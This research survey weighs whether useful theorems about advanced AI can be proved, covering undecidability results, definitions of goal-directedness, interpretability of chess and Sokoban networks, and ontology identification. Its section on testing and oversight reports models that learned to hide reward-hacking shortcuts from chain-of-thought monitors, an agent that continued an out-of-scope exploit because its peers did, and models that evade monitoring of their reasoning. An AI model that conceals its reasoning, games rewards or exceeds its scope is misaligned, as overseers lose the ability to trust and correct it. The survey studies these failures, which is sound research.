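Yudkowsky, Dalrymple and Kosoy disagree about what to prove, but they all think someone could prove a useful theorem about advanced AI. Many researchers doubt it. Some cite mathematical results about questions that no program can answer, and others cite the way modern AI learns from data. A third group thinks a proof might be possible but would come too late to matter.

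### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether that program will halt or run forever. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that uses it to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite.

Henry Rice generalised this result in 1953. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For any such property, no procedure can always decide correctly whether a program has it.

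Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume that a judge already exists, a program that takes an input and an output and approves or rejects the output. They call an AI aligned if the judge approves everything it outputs.

No verifier can correctly classify every program as aligned or misaligned. If one could, it could be used to determine, for every program M and input w, whether M halts on w, which no program can do. Someone could write a new program N that, on every input, first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then behaves like a program known to be misaligned. If M halts, N is misaligned. If M runs forever, N never outputs anything, so it counts as aligned because there is no output to reject. The verdict on N would therefore show whether M halts. If a program that outputs nothing counts as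 misaligned instead, N can imitate an aligned program and the argument still works.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that Rice's theorem concerns only input–output behaviour. The theorem therefore doesn't cover guarantees about how a program chooses, but a similar argument does. Suppose a program N runs one more step of another program M before each decision. N searches for the best action while M is still running, and for the worst action once M has halted. An algorithm that could decide whether any such N always searches for the best action could also decide whether any M halts, which no algorithm can do.

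Even a very short program may be one that nobody can certify. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they have not proved the conjecture.

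### Choosing programs that are easy to prove things about

These results are about arbitrary programs, but engineers don't have to use an arbitrary program. Rice's theorem applies to "returns the position of a highest score" as well as to "is aligned", yet the proof about the list routine takes only one paragraph because the routine has a simple loop with an obvious invariant. Researchers at MIRI have given this reply, and Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own theorem. They propose building AI systems only from a finite set of provably aligned components, using operations that provably preserve alignment. This yields infinitely many provably aligned programs but leaves out many others that are also aligned.

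One design by Melo and colleagues puts a filter around any model that always halts. A judge checks each output, and the filter replaces rejected outputs with a harmless default, so the whole system is aligned by construction. This is closer to Dalrymple's gatekeeper than to an internal guarantee, because the proof covers only the outputs and would hold whatever the model was trying to do. The design also needs a good judge, which they consider the main difficulty in practice. And if someone runs the model in a loop as an agent, approving each output separately guarantees nothing about their combined effect.

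Pérez-Acle shows that any set of checkable rules that never certifies an unsafe program must also fail to certify some safe program about as long as the rules themselves. He constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and, if it finds one, does something unsafe, such as opening a vault. If the rules certified this program, it would open the vault, and the certificate would be wrong. Since the rules never certify an unsafe program, the search never ends and the vault stays shut, so the program is safe but uncertified.

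But nobody needs to run that program. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty came from adversarial cases, not typical ones. A gatekeeper can use a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. An AI gains nothing by submitting a deliberately confusing program if the gatekeeper rejects every program without a proof.

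So undecidability does not rule out an internal or external guarantee for a program designed with the proof in mind. Such programs may all be too limited to be useful, but Rice's theorem gives no evidence about that.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita thinks this reply fails when an AI modifies itself. He accepts that people can in principle check a single fixed, finite system, though the check might take impossibly long. But each rewrite produces a new program. He proves that if the rules for turning a program into its successor are unrestricted, then for some of them no procedure can decide for every program whether the change will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, to the property of having the same status before and after the change. He concludes that nobody can certify that a system will remain safe unless its behaviour has stopped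 changing.

The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. Suppose a controller for the town's water tank retrains itself every night but must pass each command through a fixed check that it cannot alter, which limits it to 4 units an hour. Its behaviour might change every day for years, but a short proof would show that no version ever orders more than 4 units an hour. Gumbau Mezquita says that his result need not apply if the AI may make only a small, fixed set of changes to itself, though it would lose some capacity for self-improvement. The disagreement is then about how much it would lose. The Löbian obstacle is a separate problem.

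He also proves that a program can fool any checker that looks at its behaviour on only finitely many inputs, by behaving well on those inputs and badly on others. This seriously limits testing, but a proof, like the one about the list routine, works from the program's code and can cover every input. This part of his argument supports Yudkowsky's case for proof.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any set of rules meant to block harmful prompts will miss some. The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". If a checker could prove such a statement for a large n, a short program could search for the proof and then output the prompt, which would make the statement false. So the checker can't prove any of these statements for large n, even though many are true.

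That much follows, but these truths concern how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful. A filter that rejected every prompt would let no harmful ones through, even though it could not prove how compressible they were. Useful filters may well always have gaps, but this argument does not show it. Vassilev's argument is also about filtering prompts, so even a corrected version would not affect a theorem about an AI's search.

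### Learning and probability

Hibbard (2015), whose work on utility functions resembles part of the schema for Yudkowsky's theorem, considers it difficult to prove ethical properties of AI systems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes estimating the probability of failure and minimising it instead. Hibbard thinks no set of rules can adequately describe human values, so an AI should learn them statistically. His example is IBM's Watson, which beat champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with a command of language learned by statistical analysis of large amounts of text. He also expects future systems to learn models of society far too complex for people to understand, so engineers could not build in detailed safeguards as they do for self-driving cars.

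An AI has to learn about its environment from limited evidence, and its conclusions depend on the probabilities it starts with. A proof that it will achieve some goal in that environment therefore has to assume that those probabilities were suitable. If the water controller starts by assigning probability 1 to the pipe being sound, updating by Bayes' rule will never lower that probability, and the controller will release water into a cracked pipe even if its reasoning is flawless.

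The AI researcher Stan Franklin made a broader objection. Asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build general AI, he answered, "Proofs occur only in mathematics."

Yudkowsky's theorem avoids these objections because its claim is narrower. It is conditional on the AI's beliefs, so it can be true whatever probabilities the AI started with. It is also about a program, and programs are mathematical objects, which is why Klein and colleagues could prove a theorem about seL4. Franklin's remark is correct about pipes, ambulances and the physical chip. A proof also doesn't require the AI itself to reason by logic. Kosoy's regret bounds, for example, are theorems about agents that learn from data.

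But making the theorem conditional lowers its value. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors show that a theorem that accepts any beliefs guarantees very little about behaviour. And if an AI has to learn from data what people want, as Hibbard's view of human values implies, its designers cannot write down the final utility function when they state the theorem. They could instead prove that the AI pursues whatever utility function a specified learning method produces, but they would need other evidence that the method produces the right one.

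### A safeguard that arrives in time

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, which Sotala wrote with a co-author around the start of 2013, argues that the Singularity Institute would probably lose the race to build advanced AI to teams willing to use imperfect methods. The world would then need safety measures that worked on those teams' systems. The essay compares a 10% chance of achieving complete safety with a 40% chance of achieving a measure that is 40% safe. The first gives a 10% overall chance of safety and the second gives 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so the imperfect measure is the better bet.

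In a comment on Sotala's essay, Yudkowsky replied that an approach that seemed 40% safe would really be close to 0% safe, because errors would accumulate over a billion self-modifications. He added that people who settle for 40% never examine a problem closely enough to find the flaw in their design.

With the essay's numbers, the choice between working on a proof and working on imperfect measures depends on how likely Yudkowsky is to be right that imperfect measures are worthless. If that probability is q, imperfect measures have an overall chance of success of 0.16 × (1 − q). This falls below the proof's 0.10 once q exceeds 37.5%, so somebody who thinks Yudkowsky is about as likely as not to be right should prefer to work on the proof. But if the chance of a timely proof is only 1%, imperfect measures are better unless q exceeds about 94%. All these figures are illustrative, but MIRI's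 own pessimism about timing makes the 1% figure more realistic than it was in 2013.

The essay proposed developing both kinds of safety in parallel rather than abandoning theory. It conceded that a low chance of a proof might be worth pursuing if the first advanced AI were certain to improve itself extremely fast. It also argued that any real system would depart from the ideal design in ways the proof didn't cover, so even a provably Friendly design would need other safeguards. Yudkowsky accepted one use for these safeguards: automatic triggers might reveal a failing approach early enough to abandon it. But he thought it suicidal to fix the fault that set off the trigger and carry on.

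The argument from timing applies equally to internal and external guarantees. It is a reason not to rely on having either one when advanced AI arrives, but it gives no reason to think that either is impossible.

### The 2016 reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, tried to find out whether MIRI's research was worth funding. MIRI submitted five of its best results from the previous 18 months, which technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei assessed. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to compare their impressions.

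The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

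Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000. It made the smaller grant partly because it thought its own assessment might be wrong. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also wanted to support a wider range of approaches and to recognise MIRI's early work on giving AI the right values. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years and repeated the earlier reservations.

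These reviews are only indirect evidence about Yudkowsky's theorem. Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to settle. The fifth was closer to the theorem because it described how a theorem prover could reason about its own logic, which a self-modifying program might need to do. Of the five papers, this one most impressed its outside reviewer, who nevertheless noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program and that it might fail at scale.

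Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted many of the criticisms. Before the reviews, he had put the chance that outside reviewers would rate the theorem-prover paper "good" at 10%. He agreed with one adviser that researchers would most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. He also did not expect advanced AI to be based on logic, and said that building practical AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". MIRI used logic because it was the best tool available for studying how a program might reason about programs, including itself.

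Soares attributed the disagreement to two other things. He thought that without a principled understanding of how smarter-than-human AI reasons, aligning it would be much harder than the advisers believed, and he was more hopeful than they were that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. MIRI repeated the first point in its appeal to donors, *MIRI update and fundraising case*.

The second hope has fared badly. Ten years after the reviews, the leading AI systems are large neural networks, and MIRI's research did not lead companies to build a different kind. The first point is still open. The reviews did little to settle it because the papers they covered did not test how hard alignment is without such an understanding.

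### Testing and oversight

If nobody can prove much about trained models, developers can still test them and watch what they do. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that AI safety is a continuing task that can't be completed by verifying a property of a model once. Großmann recommends continuously monitoring AI's effects on society, instead of relying only on one-time certification, and repeatedly reconsidering which uses to restrict.

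Some of Großmann's reasons count only against a promise that the world will turn out well, such as that people's values conflict and change, and that systems that each behave acceptably can cause harm together. An internal guarantee does not include that promise, so these reasons cannot refute it, but they do limit what it could achieve. Großmann also argues that the general problem of verifying AI systems is computationally intractable or undecidable. This bears on both kinds of guarantee, but Großmann adds that such worst-case results do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

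Monitoring has the great advantage that people can apply it to the AI they already have, but Großmann gives plenty of evidence of its limits. When developers train a model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning, the model may learn to conceal misbehaviour. Monitoring is also less reliable when AI agents know that someone is observing them. In METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, one agent, whose reasoning was unusually easy to read, had written that the exploit was outside its intended scope, but continued because its peers were doing the same.

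Rare failures also matter, because a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. For most products, people can correct the failures and improve the next version. Yudkowsky's case for proof is strongest for systems whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

Großmann objects to MIRI's demand that AI development stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures that are already needed. However, governments could halt the most dangerous research and still require monitoring of existing systems. A long halt would also weaken the argument from timing, because mathematicians would have longer to find a proof before the AI is built. Without a halt, developers will have to rely mainly on testing and oversight, whatever mathematicians eventually prove.

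## Can "trying" be defined for a real program?

The schema for Yudkowsky's theorem replaces "trying" with an inequality. Programs can satisfy the inequality in very different ways, and some of those ways probably don't count as trying.

Suppose a machine has two buttons. On each turn, one of them pays out a coin, and a lamp lights above the one that will pay. One program, the planner, has a model of the wiring, works out how many coins to expect from each button, and presses the better one. Another program, the reflex, presses whichever button is under the lit lamp and contains nothing that represents coins. Both collect a coin every turn. It seems natural to say that the planner is trying to get coins, but less natural to say that the reflex is.

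### Every behaviour maximises something

Every policy is optimal for some utility function, as Everitt and colleagues pointed out. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

The schema fixes the utility function in advance to avoid this triviality problem. If the utility function counts coins, a third program that always presses the left button gets only about half the coins it could, so the theorem is false of that program. But the theorem is still true of the reflex.

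Someone who only wants coins might not mind, because the reflex is as good as the planner as long as the lamp is accurate. But if an electrician swaps the wires so that the lamp marks the losing button, the reflex will lose every turn, while the planner can correct its model and start winning again.

The difference also matters for self-modification. Gandhi refuses the pill because he predicts its effects and judges them to be bad, but the reflex does neither, so it has no mechanism for rejecting a bad rewrite.

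Fixing the utility function in advance also requires writing it down. Nobody writes down the goals of a trained neural network, if it has any. To find out what the network is trying to do, a researcher has to infer a utility function from its behaviour or internals, and the trivial utility functions are then candidates again.

### A search inside the program

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition depends on the system's internal structure, so the planner is an optimiser but the reflex is not, no matter how many coins it collects. The bottle cap isn't an optimiser either, though its designer is.

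With this definition, researchers could try to prove that on every run the program computes the value of each available action from its beliefs and its utility function, and returns an action with the highest computed value. Such a proof would cover the method as well as the result. It need not be much harder than a proof about the result alone, since the invariant in the proof about the list routine was also a statement about intermediate values. When programmers write the search themselves, they can point to the lines that list, score and choose actions.

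The definition is harder to apply to a network, which is a very large collection of unlabeled numbers. Nobody has stated exactly what it would take for those numbers to represent an objective explicitly. Some ordinary programs are awkward cases too. If someone recorded the planner's choice for every situation in a table, a program that looked up those choices would behave just like the planner without searching.

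Hubinger and colleagues worried mainly about systems that push the world towards a coherent but unsafe goal. They assumed that a system that performs search will have a coherent goal, but acknowledged that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

### Acting differently when the consequences differ

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents causally, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is also optimal in a sense, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

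Their main example is a mouse on ice with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three-quarters of the time, the two probabilities swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice will head left to end up on the right.

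This test distinguishes the planner from the reflex without inspecting their internals, because only the planner changes its behaviour after the electrician's visit. The corresponding theorem would be that, for every wiring in some class, the program eventually presses the button that pays. Like Kosoy's regret bounds, which have this form, it would be an external guarantee. An internal version would be that, whichever wiring the program believes in, it presses the button that is better under that wiring. The schema's inequality already implies this if the class H includes histories that lead to each belief.

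Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would not adapt if someone altered the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process of a typical reinforcement-learning system as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, which no longer changes.

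That is a reasonable account of where simple systems get their apparent goals. But it offers little reassurance about a network that has finished training, because a theorem about how training would have gone if the world had been different does not constrain what the trained network actually does. Some trained systems might still pass the test. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people adapt when told about a change, and a language model can often do the same without retraining.

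### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure.

The method starts with a utility function U and models the system as choosing each action a with probability proportional to e^(β·U(a)). The parameter β sets how reliably the system picks actions with higher utility. It chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the action with the highest utility when β is large. The score is the average log-probability that this model assigns to the system's actual choices, using the value of β that fits those choices best, minus the average for random guessing.

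Suppose an agent presses the better of two buttons 90% of the time. If the buttons are worth 1 and 0, the model matches the agent when β is ln 9, or about 2.2. The score in bits is then

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ −0.47 + 1 = 0.53.

An agent that always presses the better button scores 1 bit per decision, and one that tosses a coin scores 0. The scores of separate decisions add up, so the 90% agent scores about 5.3 bits over ten turns. A typical record of ten turns is therefore about 40 times as probable if we assume the agent wants coins as it is if we assume the agent is guessing. Doubling the value of the coins doesn't change the score, because the best β halves.

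MacDermott and colleagues deal with the triviality problem by restricting what the utility function may refer to. Every deterministic program can get the maximum score if the function may refer to the program's own actions, but the program that always presses left scores 0 if the function may refer only to coins. They note that we would therefore learn very little from measuring how far a language model is directed towards its own text.

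Kosoy's measure of agency handles the problem by penalizing complex utility functions. Roughly, a program's score is how much better it does by some utility function than randomly drawn programs would, measured in bits, minus the length of the shortest description of that utility function. If one random program in a million would collect as many coins as the planner, the planner scores about 20 bits before the penalty. If describing the goal of getting coins takes 8 bits, the final score is about 12. A utility function tailored to one program's quirks would usually take about as many bits to describe as it added to the score. No algorithm can compute the shortest description in general, so this is a tool for theory and not a practical test. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) suggest a similar preference for simple goals as one option for their own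 measure, which compares how likely a policy is under different ways of generating policies.

With the predictive definition, a theorem could state that an AI's actions fit a given goal to at least a certain number of bits per decision over a stated range of situations. Such a theorem would describe behaviour, so it would be a poor guarantee of what happens inside the AI. The planner and the reflex get the same score. An AI that imitated a benevolent one while people were watching would also match the benevolent one's score, and this possibility is why Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted to look inside. A program that always presses the losing button scores a full bit as well, although MacDermott and colleagues suggest a minus sign for such cases. They acknowledge that the score can change when the situations do, and that reverse-engineering a network might avoid this weakness.

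Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse heading for some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to end its hunger, and its behaviour may fit all three goals. The calculations can also become intractable when several agents respond to one another. For example, a mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing to mislead a rival. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well some formal model fits the system.

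They are probably right about systems whose goals an observer has to infer. The objection is much weaker against a theorem about a program whose designer wrote down the utility function, because the designer has already chosen between "this piece" and "any cheese". Whether that choice picks out the right thing in the world is a separate problem.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The structural definition would be of little use for today's AI if trained networks contained only reflexes. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for more than reflexes in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. The engine normally combines a neural network with a search that its programmers wrote, but the researchers studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers.

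The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version of it does not. In each puzzle they considered the player's second move, which comes after the opponent's reply. The network stores separate activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) for each square of the board. When the researchers replaced the activations on the square where that second move would land with activations from a slightly altered position, the network became much less likely to find the right first move. In the tenth layer, the average effect was equivalent to the probability of the right move falling from 50% to 13%. Doing the same to other squares had far smaller effects.

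They also trained a probe, a simple program that reads information out of activations, to identify the later move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

These experiments show that the network does more than react by reflex: it represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several, which is what they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers more than one sequence and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. Together, the two studies support much of the structural definition, but neither Cruz nor Jenner and colleagues claim to have found the remaining part, an objective that scores the alternatives.

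*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found that the same network can look ahead normally and still choose the wrong move. The study worked out which move the network would make if it stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at some intermediate layer would give the right solution but the final output is wrong. Many of these are short forced checkmates. Interfering with the look-ahead in these puzzles makes the right move even less likely.

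The later layers seem to override it in favour of safer play. In 87% of these puzzles the solution sacrifices material, while the network usually chooses a quiet move. When the researchers adjusted the activations so that the network responded less to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of them. The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes, because the search that supplies the network's training targets put an average of 93% of its weight on the right move when Sandmann and colleagues ran it.

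So a theorem that a network contains a search for winning moves could be true even when the network plays a losing move. To rule this out, the theorem would have to cover the whole path from the search to the output, including everything that might override the search. Under the predictive definition, however, the same puzzles are evidence against the goal of winning, even though the network has found the win.

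Leela's full engine suggests a way around this difficulty, because its programmed search, given enough time, recovers the solutions that the network overrides. A designer could put an explicit search outside the network and prove that the system always acts on the result. But if the network supplied the scores used in the search, the theorem would hold regardless of what those scores measured, as with the job applicants.

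### Plans for boxes and rhymes

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one wrong push. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

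The researchers trained probes to predict from each square's activations whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Across the board, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network seemed to abandon routes that turned out to be blocked. When they made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans improved.

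To find out whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The network normally took the short route. They then altered its activations to represent a plan that avoided the short route and set off along the long one. Edits to the last layer made the network take the long route far more often than edits with random values of similar size did.

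| Edited plan | Network solved the level by the long route | With random values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where to walk | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Where to push a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that certain groups of activations store the planned moves, and that the weights connecting them encode how each action changes a position. The network puts negative values at obstacles. These values spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can emerge.

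This strongly supports the structural definition, since the network forms alternatives, tests them against a partial model of its moves, and acts on the one that remains. The evidence for the causal definition is weaker. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the network changes its plan when walls appear or disappear, but it can see the walls, so it is responding to a new position under the same rules. A more direct test would reverse the controls, so that "up" moved the player down. If Kenton and colleagues are right about trained policies, the network would probably fail until someone retrained it.

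Language models lack the exact rules and obvious goal of Sokoban and chess. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported a modest form of planning in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model represented words that could end the line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The model therefore chose its words partly to reach a later one, which resembles the chess network's use of future moves. A theorem about trying would need a goal that the model pursues across different tasks, and the experiment did not identify one.

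Xu and Rivera looked for a more general sign of goals in language models. They trained copies of the model LLaMA-2-7B with feedback on either every word or only one or ten word-pieces in each text. They treat the sparser feedback as similar to having a distant goal. A classifier could largely distinguish the copies by their activations, even on a new set of mathematics problems. This is some evidence that training leaves a detectable trace, but the trace could reflect the amount of feedback and have little to do with goals.

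### Written reasoning is not the search

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In this text, which anyone can read, a model often lists options, compares them and picks one. The text may not show the whole search, though. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that it can leave out part of what led to the answer.

Google published an example in October 2026, when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon and introduced its safety work on the model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly)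 accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change.

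A theorem about the written text would therefore have missed more than a third of the shortcuts by the end of the run. Whatever led the model to take them was still operating, but it no longer appeared in the text. The chess puzzles also show that part of a network's computation can indicate one answer while the network outputs another, and written reasoning is itself an output.

Google tries to avoid training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, but such accidents have also happened with released models. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward signal during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected two earlier models.

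Written reasoning is still useful evidence. thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and that the model can often evade monitoring of it but does worse on hard tasks when it does. However, a proof about the AI's search has to be about the computation that selects the action.

### What would settle the question

The question is largely settled for a program with an explicit search. "Trying" can mean that the program computes the value of each available action from its beliefs and a fixed utility function, then takes an action with the highest computed value. The designer can point to each part in the code.

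For a trained network, researchers would first have to find the same parts in its activations and fix a description of them. They could then change one belief about what an action does, such as which button gives a reward, and predict the network's new choice. The test should include situations unlike those in training, especially ones where the search and the network's habits lead to different actions, as in the chess puzzles. Nobody has yet done all of this for one network, even in a game.

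If the predictions held almost everywhere, "trying" would have a definite meaning for that network, and researchers could ask whether they can prove that its weights have this property. If the predictions kept failing while the network remained competent, its search would be only one of several influences on its behaviour, and a theorem about the search would give little assurance about what the network does.

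## Can the goal be tied to the right things in the world?

A search can work exactly as its theorem describes and still pursue the wrong thing. In Yudkowsky's 2005 example, the designers of a self-improving AIXI intend its reward to be the signal from a big green button attached to the machine, but the system redefines its reward channel as an internal counter. The counter still matches the formal definition, so the theorem holds even though the button no longer has any effect.

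This AI would still be unsafe even if the phrase reliably referred to the button. Yudkowsky added that AIXI would then rearrange everything within its reach to keep the reward at its maximum, with no regard for human lives. Feature identification has to connect the criterion to what its designers had in mind, and that also has to be worth maximising.

### Diamonds and atoms

Researchers often study the first difficulty through the goal of making as much diamond as possible, because diamond seems easy to define. It consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference website to which Yudkowsky contributed, shows how even this goal can go wrong. An ontology here is the set of things that a model treats as existing.

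Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In every world-model the AI can consider, an atom is a basic object with a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function measures diamond by counting the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four others of type 6. When the AI sees the results of nuclear physics experiments, it cannot conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows that. The simplest explanation left is that a gigantic computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the AI's camera shows. The AI would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside the simulation. It would still be maximising expected diamond given its beliefs, as its theorem requires.

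If the AI can adopt nuclear physics, its new model has no type-6 objects to count. The obvious replacement is to count nuclei with six protons, but Arbital describes finding a general rule for such changes as an open problem. The replacement also raises a new question about carbon-14, which has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Whether it counts depends on why somebody wanted diamonds, so translating the goal involves a judgement about values.

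The AI could ask its programmers, but "programmer" is also a term in the old model, and the AI might be unable to identify them in a new model based on quantum fields. The problem could also arise long before the AI discovers new physics. A realistic AI would represent an aeroplane by its wings for some purposes and by its atoms for others, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time.

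### Carrying a goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), a Singularity Institute paper, partly answers this question with a method for very simple models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. It gives the probability of moving between states after each action, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

The method looks for a mapping φ that gives, for every state s of the new model, a probability for each state t of the old one. The new utility function is then

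U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t), where the sum runs over the old states t.

To find φ, a program also looks for a mapping in the other direction. The two mappings should let each model imitate the other. For example, the program translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same for sensor readings. The program starts with random mappings and makes small changes that reduce the total mismatch.

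De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best mapping from ten runs, with a second goal added for comparison.

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is one step from the right end |
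| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The second goal gives the middle square half the full score, although an agent that wanted to be one step from the end might not value being two steps away at all.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only if the models have finitely many states and the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also matches states only by their behaviour, ignoring their names. Suppose the old model includes a real diamond and a fake that gives the same sensor readings and responds the same way to every action. A mapping that swaps the two fits as well as the correct one, so the agent might guard the fake.

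### Valuing things that may not exist

The diamond example assumes that designers can at least say what they want in some model. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people's values are about latent variables, which people infer using their models of the world but do not observe directly. People see light and hear sound, but they care about trees, cars and one another's happiness.

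An AI might try to learn these values by showing someone pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. If the pictures of one world leave out a genocide happening there, the person will rank that world too highly, and the AI might learn that people want genocides kept out of the news. It should therefore aim at what people value, not at their estimates of it. But some people may value the happiness of ghosts, and not merely their own belief that the ghosts are happy. An accurate model of the world contains no ghosts, so the AI would find nothing in its model that matches this value.

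If the AI uses the person's model of the world, it will predict the world badly, but the things the person cares about may be undefined in the AI's own model. Observing behaviour doesn't fully solve this, even for a perfectly rational person, because someone may care about strangers whose lives they will never affect, and none of their choices will show how much.

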